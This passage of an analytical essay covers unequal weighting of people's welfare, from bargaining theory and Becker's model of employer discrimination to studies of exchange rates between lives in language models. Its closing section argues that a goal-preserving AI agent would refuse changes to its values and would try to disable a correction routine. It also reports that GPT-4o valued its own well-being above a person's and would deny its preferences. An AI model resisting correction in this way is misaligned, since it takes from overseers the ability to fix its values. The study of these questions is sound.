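Parfit noticed that people could often escape these situations by talking. The two parents, for example, could agree to help each other's child. X and Y could make the same bargain and move from (3, 3) to (4, 4). They would then behave like a single agent that adds their two scores. Since (2W<sub>A</sub> + W<sub>B</sub>) + (W<sub>A</sub> + 2W<sub>B</sub>) = 3W<sub>A</sub> + 3W<sub>B</sub>, the two partial agents would together weight A and B equally.

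This encouraging result depends on the two biases being equally strong and equally well represented. If a third agency had the same weights as X, the sum would be 5W<sub>A</sub> + 4W<sub>B</sub>, and group B's weight would fall to 0.8 of group A's. If every agency favoured group A as strongly as X does, it would fall to ½. Agencies also don't have to count their scores equally, and a stronger one will usually ask for its score to count for more.

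John Nash proposed a formula for such bargains in 1950. The parties choose the outcome that maximizes the product of their gains over the welfare each could reach without a deal. Suppose groups A and B bargain for themselves over the range of policies used earlier, where resources allow any combination up to W<sub>A</sub>² + W<sub>B</sub>² = 100. Without a deal, group B gets nothing. The table shows how the bargain changes as the welfare group A could reach without a deal rises.

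| A's welfare without a deal | A's welfare with a deal | B's welfare with a deal | Implied weight of B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7.07 | 7.07 | 1 |
| 6.71 | 8.94 | 4.47 | ½ |
| 9 | 9.67 | 2.55 | 0.26 |
| 10 | 10 | 0 | 0 |

The last column gives the weight on group B's welfare, with group A's at 1, that would lead an agent to choose the same policy. In the second row, group A gains 2.24 units from the bargain and group B gains 4.47. In Nash's formula, each party's implied weight is inversely proportional to its gain, so B's weight is half of A's and the bargain matches the half-weight agent's choice. The party with less to gain gets more weight because it loses less if the bargain fails.

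This outcome arises because group A has better alternatives, not because anyone believes that group B matters less, yet it is the same outcome a biased minister would have chosen. The equal weight in the first row doesn't come from a belief that people are equal either, since it would disappear if group A found another way to get what it wanted.

In *Morals by Agreement* (1986), David Gauthier tried to base morality on bargaining. He measured each party's concession as the share of its possible gain that it gives up, and held that rational parties make the largest concession as small as possible. If group A can get 6.71 units by itself, his rule gives it about 8.81 and gives group B about 4.73, with each conceding 36% of its possible gain. Group B gets slightly more than it would under Nash's formula, but both rules start from what the parties could get without a deal.

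The bottom row describes people whose cooperation nobody needs. If group A can already reach 10 units without group B, no deal can improve its position, so group B has nothing to offer and receives nothing. Gauthier accepted that animals and some severely disabled people fall outside a morality based on mutual benefit. But he didn't let a party's starting point include anything it gained by making another party worse off, so group A couldn't count units it had taken by robbing group B. This rule limits what the strong may take from the weak, but doesn't require them to share.

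People who can't bargain for themselves may have friends who can do it for them. If Y cares about group B and has something X wants, Y can trade it for a larger share for group B. But Y's concern for group B is itself an unequal weighting, and group B's share would shrink if Y became poorer or lost interest.

Bargaining also rewards bluffing. In *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning*, Critch (2017) warns that when two parties want to build a machine to act for both of them, one may exaggerate how good its alternatives are to get the other to concede it a higher weight. He adds that efficiency does not protect either party, since a policy that serves one and ignores the other can be efficient.

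### Weights that follow predictions

The bargains so far settle the weights once, but parties with different beliefs can do better by letting the weights change. Critch and Russell (2017) illustrate this in *Servant of Many Masters* with Alice and Bob, who are about to receive a cake and will let a robot divide it. Each values a whole cake at 30, half at 20 and none at 0. Neither cares about the cake's colour, but Alice is 90% sure it will be red and Bob is 90% sure it will be green.

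If the robot halves the cake, Alice and Bob each get 20. Suppose they instead tell it to give Alice the whole cake if it is red and Bob the whole cake if it is green. Each expects 0.9 × 30 = 27 from this plan, so both prefer it. A robot with fixed weights can't follow the plan. It would halve the cake or, if one person's weight were more than twice the other's, give that person everything regardless of colour. Critch and Russell prove that any fixed weighting leaves at least one of them expecting less than 27.

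Their general theorem describes every efficient policy for two parties. After seeing some evidence o, the robot must choose the action that maximizes

w<sub>1</sub>P<sub>1</sub>(o)E<sub>1</sub>(U<sub>1</sub>) + w<sub>2</sub>P<sub>2</sub>(o)E<sub>2</sub>(U<sub>2</sub>)

Here w<sub>1</sub> is Alice's initial weight, P<sub>1</sub>(o) is the probability she gave this evidence in advance, given what the robot had done, and E<sub>1</sub>(U<sub>1</sub>) is her expected utility under her updated beliefs. The other three terms are Bob's. If they start with equal weights and the cake is red, Alice's weight is multiplied by 0.9 and Bob's by 0.1. She now counts nine times as much as he does, and she gets the cake.

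We saw earlier that an agent whose relative weights change can lose money by trading back and forth. The robot avoids this because its plan specifies in advance how each observation will change the weights. Critch and Russell show that it acts like an agent that has one unchanging utility function and is unsure which of two worlds it is in. In one world, Alice's beliefs describe how things work and only her utility counts, and in the other, the same is true for Bob. Such an agent maximizes expected utility, so the earlier proof covers it.

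The theorem doesn't favour equal weights. Suppose Bob starts with half of Alice's weight. A green cake would raise his weight to 4.5 times hers, and a red one would reduce it to an eighteenth of hers. If they had agreed about the colour, either result would have multiplied both weights by the same number, so hers would have stayed twice his. Critch and Russell derive Harsanyi's fixed weighted sum as this special case.

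It isn't obvious that good forecasters deserve more welfare, either. Alice and Bob both welcome the bet because each thinks the other is wrong. A baker who considers red and green equally likely would value the bet at only 15 for each of them and advise them to share the cake. As with the middleman, each makes a choice that looks good to him or her, but someone who takes neither side can see that they are wasting something.

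### The employer who pays to discriminate

Competition might remove an unequal weighting even if nobody argues against it. The economist Gary Becker developed this idea in *The Economics of Discrimination* (1957). The employer in his model dislikes associating with a certain group, which isn't quite the same as discounting its welfare, but both preferences can cost money.

Suppose members of groups A and B do a job equally well, and the going wage is $20 an hour for A and $16 for B. An employer with no prejudice hires members of B. Becker's prejudiced employer acts as if their wage were higher than it is. If his prejudice adds 30%, he treats the $16 as $20.80 and hires members of A instead. With 50 workers, each working 2,000 hours a year, he pays $400,000 a year more in wages than if he had hired members of B.

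He isn't being exploited when he pays this price. Avoiding members of B is worth $4.80 an hour to him and costs him $4, so by his own standard he comes out 80 cents ahead. Becker wrote that someone who discriminates must "either pay or forfeit income for this privilege", much as other people pay for a sea view. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, it can be rational to accept a bet that is certain to lose money if one values something else that comes with it. To money-pump him, someone would have to get him to pay to replace his workers from B with workers from A, and then pay again to change back.

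Paying the higher wage may still put him out of business. A rival that hires members of B has lower costs, so it can cut prices or expand. As it hires more of them, it bids up their wages, and the gap between $16 and $20 narrows. Kenneth Arrow concluded in 1973 that in the long run "only the least discriminatory firms survive".

That conclusion depends on how much the owner minds a low return. A wealthy owner may accept one for decades to run the firm he wants. If he would rather stay in business, he can hire members of B and go on disliking them. Whether he would also have a reason to stop disliking them is a separate question.

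### Which firms went under?

Becker's prediction is hard to test because economists rarely observe prejudice directly. Pager (2016), in *Are Firms That Discriminate More Likely to Go Out of Business?*, had an unusually direct measure. In 2004 she and her colleagues sent teams of three young men, one black, one white and one Latino, to apply in person for jobs at 170 businesses in New York City. The men were matched for age, appearance and manner, and carried fictitious résumés showing equal education and experience. Employers called back or hired the white applicants in 31% of cases, the Latino applicants in 25% and the black applicants in 15%.

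Pager later found 139 of these employers in a national database of businesses and checked which were still listed in 2010, after the financial crisis. She classified 33 as having discriminated against the black applicant. Of these, 36% had disappeared, compared with 17% of the others. The odds of failure were 2.8 times as high for the discriminators, and between 2.9 and 3.3 times as high once she controlled for size, sales assets and industry.

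These are striking numbers from a small sample. The 36% represents 12 firms, about six more than would have failed at the other employers' rate. Each classification also rests on a single visit by a team, and an employer might reject one applicant and call another for reasons unrelated to race. Such errors would normally hide a real difference rather than create one, but they make its size hard to judge.

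Pager called discrimination a reliable sign that a firm would fail, but she declined to conclude that it caused the firms to fail. Employers often told interviewers that they hired on a "gut feeling", and someone who hires that way may manage money that way too.

Even if we take the result at face value, competition removed discriminators slowly. They made up 24% of the sample in 2004 and 19% of the firms that survived to 2010. Their share fell by about a fifth over six years that included a severe recession, and this doesn't count any new firms that prejudiced owners opened in the meantime.

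Other studies measure prejudice less directly. Hellerstein, Neumark and Troske reported in 2002, as Pager recounts, that American manufacturing plants that employed more women made higher profits, especially if they faced little competition. This fits Becker's theory, since sheltered firms can afford to discriminate and those that don't can profit from the cheaper labour. But over five years, these plants didn't grow faster or change hands as the theory would suggest. Andrea Weber and Christine Zulehner found in 2014 that firms with fewer women than their industry's average tended to have lower survival rates, according to IndustryWeek's *Companies That Discriminate Fail (Eventually)*. However, a low share of women could reflect who applied rather than prejudice.

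Researchers have also studied how wages change when an industry becomes more competitive. Sandra Black and Philip Strahan found in 2001 that after American states deregulated banking, men's wages in the industry fell by about 12% and women's by about 3%. Protected banks had apparently been sharing their extra profits mainly with men. Pager objects that many things affect relative wages, and that such studies reveal little about what discrimination costs an employer.

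### What does competition reward?

Together these studies make it plausible that discriminating against productive workers is often bad for business, but they don't show that competition favours giving everyone equal weight. Becker's employer loses money because he turns down profitable dealings with group B. If his customers shared his prejudice and would pay more to be served by members of A, discriminating would be the profitable choice, and an owner without prejudice would have to imitate him or lose sales.

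Governments face even less of this kind of pressure. No rival can displace Weber's health ministry by building a better clinic for group B. If the members of B are foreigners, they can't vote her out, and a rival politician who promised to give them full weight might lose votes among the citizens who would pay for it.

The employer who does best in Becker's model cares only about profit. He hires members of B as readily as members of A, but he gives the welfare of both groups no weight. If unguarded machinery is cheaper and no law or lawsuit makes him pay for injuries, he will let it maim workers from either group. An employer who cared about his workers and bought the guards would have higher costs, which would put him at a competitive disadvantage, just as prejudice does for a prejudiced employer.

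## Do AI models weight lives unequally, and do more coherent models do so less?

Weber and the two aid agencies are imaginary, so we could give them any weights we liked. Since 2025, researchers have also looked for unequal weights in large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Researchers have to infer any exchange rates between lives from the choices these models make. Coherence doesn't require equal weights, but the two might still occur together in practice, perhaps because the same training produces both.

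### From A-or-B answers to an exchange rate

In *Utility Engineering* (2025), Mazeika, Yin and colleagues developed the method that several later studies adapted. They describe two outcomes, such as ten Americans surviving an illness and ten Japanese people surviving it, and the model must answer A or B. Its answer can vary from trial to trial and depend on which option comes first. In the version of the paper presented at the NeurIPS machine-learning conference, they therefore asked each question 20 times, ten times in each order, and recorded how often the model chose each outcome.

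They then fit a utility to every outcome. Each utility is a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ², which allows for the variation in the answers. The predicted probability that the model chooses x over y is

P(x over y) = Φ((μ<sub>x</sub> − μ<sub>y</sub>) / √(σ<sub>x</sub>² + σ<sub>y</sub>²))

Here Φ is the standard normal distribution function, which turns 0 into a probability of 50% and 1 into 84%. So if x's mean is 1 higher than y's and each variance is ½, the model should choose x in 84% of trials. A program adjusts all the means and variances until the predictions match the recorded choices as closely as possible.

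To compare lives, Mazeika and colleagues vary the number of people in each group and fit a curve through the resulting utilities:

U(N) = a ln N + b

N is the number of lives, b is the utility of one life, and a is how strongly the model responds to larger numbers. N Japanese lives and M American lives are worth the same when the two curves have the same height, which gives

M = exp((a<sub>Japan</sub> ln N + b<sub>Japan</sub> − b<sub>US</sub>) / a<sub>US</sub>)

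Suppose a is 1 for both countries, and b is 2.3 for Japan and 0 for the United States. One Japanese life is then worth e<sup>2.3</sup>, or about 10, American lives, and 100 Japanese lives are worth about 1,000. This ratio is the same for any number of lives, as it is for the half-weight agent. But if a were 1.2 for American lives, one Japanese life would be worth about 6.8 American lives, and 100 Japanese lives would be worth only about 315. A single published rate may therefore describe the model's choices only for some numbers of lives.

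A model that responds weakly to the number of lives can also have a large exchange rate without strongly preferring either group. Suppose a is 0.2 for both countries and b is 0.46 higher for Japan. The rate is again e<sup>0.46/0.2</sup>, or about 10. Yet with variances of ½, the model would choose one Japanese life over one American life only 68% of the time. Its stranger fault is that it would also choose ten American lives over one only 68% of the time.

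### Few cycles and a ten-to-one rate

Mazeika and colleagues tested 23 models on 500 outcomes, ranging from receiving a kayak to an asteroid striking the Earth. These outcomes form 124,750 pairs, so an algorithm picked the most informative ones, about 9,000 under the default settings. To test for transitivity, the researchers drew sets of three outcomes at random and estimated how often each model's preferences formed a cycle. The rate fell steeply as models became more capable and was below 1% for the largest ones.

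A single utility function also predicted the choices of more capable models better. Mazeika and colleagues report that the utilities fitted to GPT-4o, OpenAI's 2024 model, predicted 92% of the choices not used in the fitting, compared with 50.3% for random answers. GPT-4o's rate of cycles seems to have been above 1%, since they give its logarithm as −1.61, which means about 2.5% if the logarithm is to base 10. More capable models also came closer to valuing a gamble at the expected utility of its outcomes.

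But Mazeika and colleagues also found that GPT-4o would trade roughly 10 American lives for 1 Japanese life. It valued Chinese lives above American ones, and Pakistani lives above Chinese ones. It also valued its own well-being above a middle-class American's, with both measured in years of healthy life. They add that the model may deny preferring one country's people if asked outright.

The same study therefore found both low cyclicity and unequal rates. GPT-4o's preferences fit a single utility function well, and its rate was ten to one. This is unsurprising, because the earlier proof holds for any fixed weights.

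The study also shows that a model can score well on one test of coherence and badly on another. The researchers asked models to choose between $1,000 now and various sums after a delay of 1 to 60 months. As models got larger, hyperbolic discounting fitted their answers better and exponential discounting fitted them worse. Hyperbolic discounting can lead to costly reversals, but one option was always immediate, so we don't know whether these models would reverse their plans.

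More capable models also had more similar utilities, which Mazeika and colleagues tentatively attribute to overlap in their training text. This convergence needn't make models weight lives more equally. If the shared text favours one nationality, two models could agree more closely even as both moved further from a rate of 1.

### Ten American lives or fewer than two?

The original question asks which of two observations about the world the model would prefer, without stating that choosing to save one group means letting the other die. A model could treat the options as two pieces of news, either of which might be true, and choose the more welcome one. Mazeika and colleagues acknowledge the related problem that their questions don't specify what the model should assume about the world beforehand. For example, a model that believed cancer had already been cured would see little value in news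 of a cure.

The same might happen with nationalities. If a model assumed that American hospitals would have saved their patients anyway, it would place little value on news of ten American survivors, however much it valued American lives. The researchers tried to rule this out by specifying that the patients would otherwise die, but the rates reportedly changed little.

A more thorough rewording makes a large difference. Each option now states who survives and who dies, so that one might read "600 Christians live and 500 Muslims die" and the other the reverse. An independent rerun of the published code on GPT-4o gave these rates:

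| Exchange rate | Original wording | Reworded |
|---|---|---|
| American lives per Japanese life | 6.2 | 1.7 |
| Christian lives per atheist life | 5.9 | 1.4 |
| Japanese lives per Nigerian life | 1.87 | 1.21 |

GPT-4o still ranked Nigerian lives above Japanese and Japanese above American, but most of the gap between Japanese and American lives disappeared. These estimates are noisy, so a rate of 1.4 may be hard to tell from 1.

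Defenders of the original wording can fairly reply that the two versions describe different states of the world, so the fitted utilities needn't match. But this reply undermines the usual reading of the exchange rates. If the original rate measures how welcome two pieces of news are, we can't infer from it how many Americans the model would let die to save one Japanese person.

If both versions ask about the same lives, GPT-4o resembles the hospital whose two offices used different rates. Under the original wording, it would give up six American lives to save one Japanese life. Under the new wording, it would give up that Japanese life to save two Americans. The net result would be four American deaths with no gain to anyone. Using any single rate, including 6.2, would have prevented this.

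Another objection is that the models were allowed only two answers, so one that counts everyone equally couldn't say that it makes no difference whether ten Americans or ten Japanese people are saved. Ariba Khan, Stephen Casper and Dylan Hadfield-Menell found in 2025 that GPT-4o chose equality when they offered it a neutral option. This is good evidence that the forced choice exaggerates the preference, but the forced choice alone doesn't explain the ten-to-one rate. An egalitarian who always broke ties in favour of Japan would still save eleven Americans rather than ten Japanese people. A model could also choose the neutral option without counting people equally, for example if it treated one Japanese life as equal to five American lives.

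Mazeika and colleagues partly anticipated this problem. They suggest that a model may show indifference by always choosing the option listed first, and averaging over both orders turns such answers into a 50% preference for each option.

The original experiment also had models answer without reasoning first. *Utility Engineering*'s first author later reported that letting them reason before answering brought the exchange rates much closer to 1, though he gave no figures at the time. If the effect is as large as he suggested, the ten-to-one figure reflects answers given without reasoning, and a system that deliberated about whom to save might behave quite differently. The main text of the paper's NeurIPS version still describes the rates as revealing "concerning biases".

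In October 2025, an informal replication on a blog applied the method to race and sex in newer models. By its estimates, Claude Sonnet 4.5 valued saving a white person one eighth as much as saving a Black person. GPT-5 valued most races almost equally, but valued white people only about one twentieth as much as the others. Grok 4 Fast was roughly egalitarian. These figures are open to the same objections as the original ones, so we should be cautious about their sizes, but they suggest that GPT-4o wasn't the only model to give unequal answers.

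The blog also reports that, among categories related to immigration, Claude Haiku 4.5 valued "undocumented immigrants" most and "illegal aliens" second least. These are largely the same people, so the model's weighting depends on the label and isn't fixed.

### Rates that depend on the task

People usually ask a chatbot for help with a task, and the task could affect the answer even if the options stay the same. *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues, 2026) tested this with more than 1.2 million choices from five models. The models either answered the question on its own or chose while writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video blog script, and they could reason at moderate length before choosing.

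The ordering of 50 outcomes stayed broadly the same under these changes. But exchange rates, such as the number of lives in one region that equal one life in another, shifted by a median factor of 2.47. If a model gave group B half the weight of group A in one context, a shift of this size would change that weight to about 0.2 or 1.24 in another, and at 1.24 the model would favour group B.

Rewording a question without changing its context had much less effect. Trhlik and colleagues note that the preferences Mazeika's group measured had persisted when questions were translated into seven languages, rephrased or given with unrelated text. A measurement can thus be reliable for one kind of question and still poorly predict what a model will do in another setting.

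Trhlik and colleagues also asked the models to compare 15 countries on six traits, ranging from "better vibes" to higher life expectancy. Changing the context significantly altered the models' choices in 37% of tests. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was the most sensitive model, with significant changes in 33 of 60 tests, and the small Llama 3.1 8B was the least, with 15. Some of these changes may reflect good writing rather than incoherence, since a travel blogger and a newspaper needn't praise the same country. But it is harder to see why the purpose of the text should affect which country a model picks as more democratic or as having the higher life expectancy, and 31% of the tests on those two traits still showed a significant change.

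An experiment with money may help explain why rankings are stable while exchange rates aren't. Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, asked twelve models to choose between investments with stated returns and risks. The choices were transitive or nearly so. But moving an option within the list could change how strongly a model preferred it, and so could adding a third investment that was plainly worse than one of the other two. This instability affected the choice only when the model was close to indifferent.

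An exchange rate is the point at which a model is indifferent. GPT-4o might prefer 100 Japanese lives to 1 American life in every context, while small changes in the question shift the number of American lives that balances one Japanese life. If so, researchers are estimating the rates from the choices most sensitive to such changes.

### Are more capable models more coherent?

Later tests give conflicting results on whether coherence rises with capability. Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, argue that fitting a utility function to a fixed list of choices is too easy a test of coherence. If a model prefers a statement A to B, it should also prefer an improved version of A to B. They took statements from the *Utility Engineering* list and built a ladder of seven versions of each, from least to most desirable. One ladder might run from a law that barely protects religious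 minorities to one that protects them fully.

After checks by people and another AI model, 100 ladders remained. Each model compared every rung with the same 30 outside statements, and Ajayi and colleagues recorded how often it preferred the rung. A coherent model should choose a higher rung over a given statement at least as often as a lower one. If it chooses the fourth rung 50% of the time and the fifth 48%, the whole ladder fails against that statement. Across 16 model configurations, the share of passes ranged from 10% to 80% and averaged about 60%.

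When the models compared two rungs of the same ladder directly, they chose the higher one in about 97% of trials. The failures appeared when the models compared each rung with some other outcome. A model might prefer the fifth rung to the fourth, but choose the fourth over the other outcome more often than it chose the fifth over that outcome.

Larger models didn't consistently do better. Without reasoning, the smallest version of OpenAI's GPT-5.4 passed 25% of the time, the middle one 54% and the largest 41%. The table shows that reasoning helped more. Its last two columns give the share of comparisons with a statistically significant trend across the seven rungs.

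| Model | Passes, no reasoning | Passes, reasoning | Clear trend, no reasoning | Clear trend, reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 25.3% | 58.2% | 86.1% | 76.8% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% | 82.3% | 70.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.3% | 58.6% | 77.2% | 66.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 80.1% | 63.5% | 58.0% |
| Nemotron-3-Super | 71.9% | 74.0% | 89.6% | 74.3% |
| GLM-4.5 | 79.5% | 70.7% | 79.1% | 75.8% |

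Reasoning raised the pass rate of every model here except GLM-4.5, but it made a clear trend less common in all six. A model also passes if it gives the same answer at every rung, so some of the improvement may come from models that choose one statement regardless of the rung. That can be coherent, since a person might prefer ending a war to any imaginable improvement in the bus service, but it means a higher score doesn't necessarily reflect finer judgment.

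Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026), in *AI Revealed Preferences*, reach the opposite conclusion about capability. They let 20 models choose between tasks, such as answering one question or another, and then made them do the tasks they chose. Models that scored higher on a general capability index had fewer cycles and stronger preferences. This result supports the original finding from Mazeika's group, and it comes from choices that had some consequence.

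The two results conflict partly because their tests differ. Wang and colleagues looked for cycles among separate tasks, which a model can often rank easily because it strongly prefers some to others. Ajayi and colleagues looked for reversals between neighbouring rungs, where a difference of a few percentage points is enough to fail. More capable models may well be better at ranking very different things without being better at keeping small differences in order. Small differences matter for exchange rates because we need to know whether a model would switch at two American lives or at six.

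The studies also compare different ranges of models. Wang and colleagues used models from ten providers, with scores from 12 to 57 on the index. The GPT-5.4 models come from one family, and developers often train small models on the output of larger ones, so a small model can behave much like a large one. But this can't explain everything, because Ministral 3B, a small model from another company, passed about as often without reasoning as the full GPT-5.4 did with reasoning.

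Neither study measured exchange rates between groups of people, but the ladder results vary by subject. Without reasoning, models passed 68% of the time on statements about life and species, but only 40% on religion. With reasoning, the figures were 89% and 43%. We therefore can't assume that a model's overall coherence reflects how consistently it treats lives.

### One ranking of persons, or several?

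Asking models whom to sacrifice comes closer to measuring how they weight persons. Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, used 50 characters from the Moral Machine, an experiment about a runaway car that must hit one person or another. They asked seven models whom to sacrifice in every pair of characters, using four wordings and both orders. GPT-OSS 20B, an open model from OpenAI, tended to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman. But it strongly preferred to sacrifice the old woman rather than the athlete.

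One explanation is that the model has a single ranking and sometimes makes mistakes. Chawla and colleagues tested this with a condition called strong stochastic transitivity. If a model chooses x over y 90% of the time and y over z 90% of the time, it should choose x over z at least 90% of the time. Any single ranking satisfies this condition if the random errors follow the same pattern for every option. In nearly every case, the models violated the condition far more than chance would predict, even when the researchers compared only answers to the same wording in the same order.

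This doesn't fully refute the method in *Utility Engineering*, which gives each outcome its own variance, so a single ranking can violate the condition. If the utility of z varies much more than the others, a model can choose x over y almost every time but x over z only 69% of the time. But even with unequal variances, a single ranking can't produce a cycle like the one involving the athlete, the executive and the old woman.

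Chawla and colleagues propose that a model mixes several consistent rankings, and that a different one may guide each answer. Such mixtures often predicted unseen choices better than a single ranking did. On the Moral Machine, describing GPT-OSS 20B's choices took the equivalent of nearly four rankings and DeepSeek-R1 14B's nearly five, but Gemma 4 31B's took only one. Having a single ranking doesn't make Gemma 4 egalitarian, because an egalitarian would have no order in which to sacrifice people and would have to choose at random.

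In *Do large language models rank moral values?*, Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026) find much less support for mixtures of rankings. They asked five models which of two moral violations was worse, such as an act of disloyalty or an act of unfairness. Of 60 sets of choices, 60% fitted a single ranking that the model usually followed, but only 13% fitted one that it followed at least 90% of the time, and 22% fitted a mixture.

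Fewer sets fitted a mixture of rankings than a single ranking. This is possible because a single ranking only has to match the model's majority choices, while a mixture has to match how often the model makes each choice. Suppose a model chooses x over y 90% of the time, y over z 90% of the time and x over z 60% of the time. The majority choices fit the ranking x, y, z. But in a mixture that matches the first two rates, at most 10% of the rankings can put y above x and at most 10% can put z above y, so at least 80% must put x above z, which is more than the observed 60%.

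The two studies also tested mixtures of rankings differently. Chawla and colleagues tested whether a mixture predicted choices better than a single ranking, and allowed for the model answering some questions at random. Wasson and colleagues tested whether choices satisfied the mathematical conditions that every mixture must meet, without a separate allowance for random answers. A mixture could easily pass the first test and fail the second. The studies also used different models and questions, so their results don't settle whether a model's choices about persons come from several rankings.

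Wasson and colleagues found a problem that affects the earlier work more directly. Reversing the order of the two options changed a model's ranking, or whether it had one, in 26 of 30 cases. Yet when they averaged each model's answers over all the sets and both orders, four of the five models appeared to have a neat ranking. For three of those four, that ranking matched none that the model had shown in any individual set.

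Mazeika's group also averaged over the two orders before testing for cycles. If a model reacts to the order only because it is indifferent between the options, averaging is a sensible correction. But if the model has different rankings in the two orders, averaging can make it look more coherent than it is. Averaging could partly explain the very low rate of cycles in *Utility Engineering*. Even then, the cycles it removed would show that the model's weights vary with the order of the question, not that they are equal on average.

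### Comparing coherence with equality

None of these studies tests whether more coherent models have more equal exchange rates. Mazeika's group came closest by measuring coherence in 23 models and exchange rates in some of them, but didn't compare the two. The studies from 2026 mostly measured coherence without exchange rates. Trhlik and colleagues measured how far rates moved between contexts, which doesn't show how equal the rates are, because a rate can stay at 10 in every context or vary widely around 1.

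GPT-4o shows that a model can score well for coherence and still have unequal exchange rates, at least under the original wording. But one model is little evidence of a general tendency. To test for one, researchers could take the natural logarithm of each model's exchange rates and ignore the sign, so that a rate of 1 scores 0, while 10 and 1/10 both score 2.3. They could then check whether models with fewer cycles had lower scores.

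A model that answers at random has no preference between nationalities, so it might look egalitarian, although it would also choose at random between one death and a thousand. If weak models behave like this, more coherent models will look less egalitarian simply because they have preferences. But a model with noisy answers can also get an extreme exchange rate by accident, especially if the number of lives has little effect on its answers. That would make incoherent models look more biased than they are. A fair comparison would therefore leave out models that can't reliably choose a hundred lives over one from the same group, and would use the reworded questions, in which each option states who dies.

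Reasoning is the most promising candidate for a link between coherence and equal weighting, since it raised most pass rates in the ladder tests and reportedly brought exchange rates closer to 1. But these results come from different models and different questions. Even if the same models showed both effects, coherence might not be what makes the rates more equal. A model that reasons before answering may retrieve the principle that all lives count the same, which is common in its training text, and apply it. If the training text had instead contained the principle that members of group B count for half, a model could apply that just as carefully.

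## Would an agent that can change its own values remove the weighting?

A person who notices a prejudice in herself can try to get rid of it. Some AI researchers expect that advanced systems will be able to rewrite their own values directly. Such a system could set group B's weight to 1. Whether it would do so depends on which values it uses to judge the change.

### Judging new weights by old ones

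Suppose that next year the half-weight agent must choose between policies P and Q from the earlier examples, which give groups A and B (10, 0) and (6, 6). It scores them 10 and 9, so if it keeps its weights it will pick P. If it adopts equal weights now, it will score them 10 and 12 next year and pick Q. But it judges that change by its present weights, under which Q is worth 1 unit less than P. So it will refuse to change, and would give up as much as 1 unit of value to stop anyone from changing it.

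Omohundro (2008), in *The Basic AI Drives*, argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design will have certain "drives", or tendencies that remain unless something counteracts them. One is to preserve their own goals, because a goal is more likely to be achieved if the system's future self still pursues it. Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016), in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, turned this argument into mathematics. At each step in their model, an agent chooses what to do in the world and also which utility function to have at the next step. They compare three kinds of agent, which would value a switch from half weight to equal weights as follows:

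| Agent | Value of keeping half weight | Value of switching | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | 10 | 12 | Switches |
| Ignorant | 10 | 10 | Might do either |
| Realistic | 10 | 9 | Keeps half weight |

The hedonistic agent judges the future by whatever utility function it will have then. It adopts equal weights because Q will then score 12. It would prefer to give group B a weight of 3, since Q would then score 24, so the change to equal weights is not moral progress, though it might look like it. The agent would most prefer a function that gives every outcome the highest possible score. Everitt and colleagues illustrate this with a chess program that uses a bug to replace its utility function with one that always returns 1, after which winning at chess no longer affects its utility.

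The ignorant agent judges the future by its current utility function but doesn't realize that a new function would change its behaviour. It expects to pick P whether or not it changes its function, so it could adopt any weights by accident.

The realistic agent also uses its present function, but it correctly predicts what it would do after the change. Everitt and colleagues prove that if such an agent starts with the best policy by its original function, any change it makes to itself will leave its actions just as good by that function. The agent gives every possible observation some probability, so a policy that would act worse after any one of them has a lower expected utility than the old policy. An agent that picks the best option won't adopt it. *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) had proved a similar result for agents that modify themselves only for a definite gain. The later theorem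 also covers agents that break ties arbitrarily.

The theorem does allow an agent to change its weights if the change won't affect what it does. If policy R, which gives (8, 5), is also available next year, the agent will pick R with either half weight or equal weights. It could then switch weights for no reason, provided that it never expected to face a decision where the two weightings would lead it to choose differently.

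This argument does not favour inequality. An agent with equal weights that considered adopting half weight would expect to pick P instead of Q after the change, count this as a loss of 2, and refuse. The same tendency would preserve either a fair weighting or a prejudiced one. Everitt and colleagues warn that this tendency is little consolation if the original utility function is bad.

### When would a consistent agent change its weights?

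The agent may change its weights if somebody offers it enough in return. Suppose a donor offers 3 extra units of welfare for group A if the agent adopts equal weights. By its present weights, the agent values switching at 9 + 3 = 12 and not switching at 10, so it accepts. Any offer above 1 unit would be enough, and once it had equal weights, it would want more than 2 units to change back. But a rich ally who disliked group B could also use such an offer to get an egalitarian agent to give group B half weight. Whoever makes the offer must also be able to verify the change, or the agent could accept the benefit and keep its old weights.

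An agent may also be uncertain about its own values. Suppose it thinks there is a 50% chance that B's welfare matters as much as A's, and a 50% chance that B's welfare doesn't matter at all. B's expected weight is then one half, so for now the agent makes the same choices as Weber, the health minister who gives group B half weight. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) discusses a proposal of this kind by Daniel Dewey, in which an agent averages several candidate utility functions, weighting each by its probability given what the agent has observed. A single unchanging function would produce the same behaviour.

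This agent wants to learn which of its candidate functions is right. If it could find out before choosing between P and Q, it would pick Q and get 12 if B's welfare matters, or pick P and get 10 if it doesn't. It would get 11 on average, compared with 10 if it has to choose now. But it has no reason to expect the answer to favour group B, because B's weight is as likely to fall to 0 as to rise to 1. The expected weight stays at one half.

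If new information changes the agent's utility function, and not just its beliefs about which function is right, a realistic agent will want to stop learning. For example, if its designers installed a routine that raised B's weight whenever someone complained, the agent would see each increase as a future loss and try to switch the routine off.

Finally, an agent might value being corrected. The proof for realistic agents assumes that utility depends on what happens in the world and not on which utility function the agent has. Suppose the agent's designers add 5 units of utility to any outcome in which it has the weights they last approved. If they approve equal weights, the agent values switching at 9 + 5 = 14 and refusing at 10, so it switches. AI researchers use the term corrigibility for a willingness to accept such changes. This agent would be just as willing to give group B no weight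 if its designers approved that.

### Three repairs for conflicting rates

An agent whose exchange rates conflict, like the hospital with two offices, has a reason of its own to change them. Suppose it counts one unit of group A's welfare as worth one unit of group B's when it plans clinics, but three when it plans flood defences. It could then trade away 2.9 units of B's welfare for 1 unit of A's in a flood decision, and trade that unit back for 1.1 units of B's in a clinic decision. B would have lost 1.8 units and nobody would have gained.

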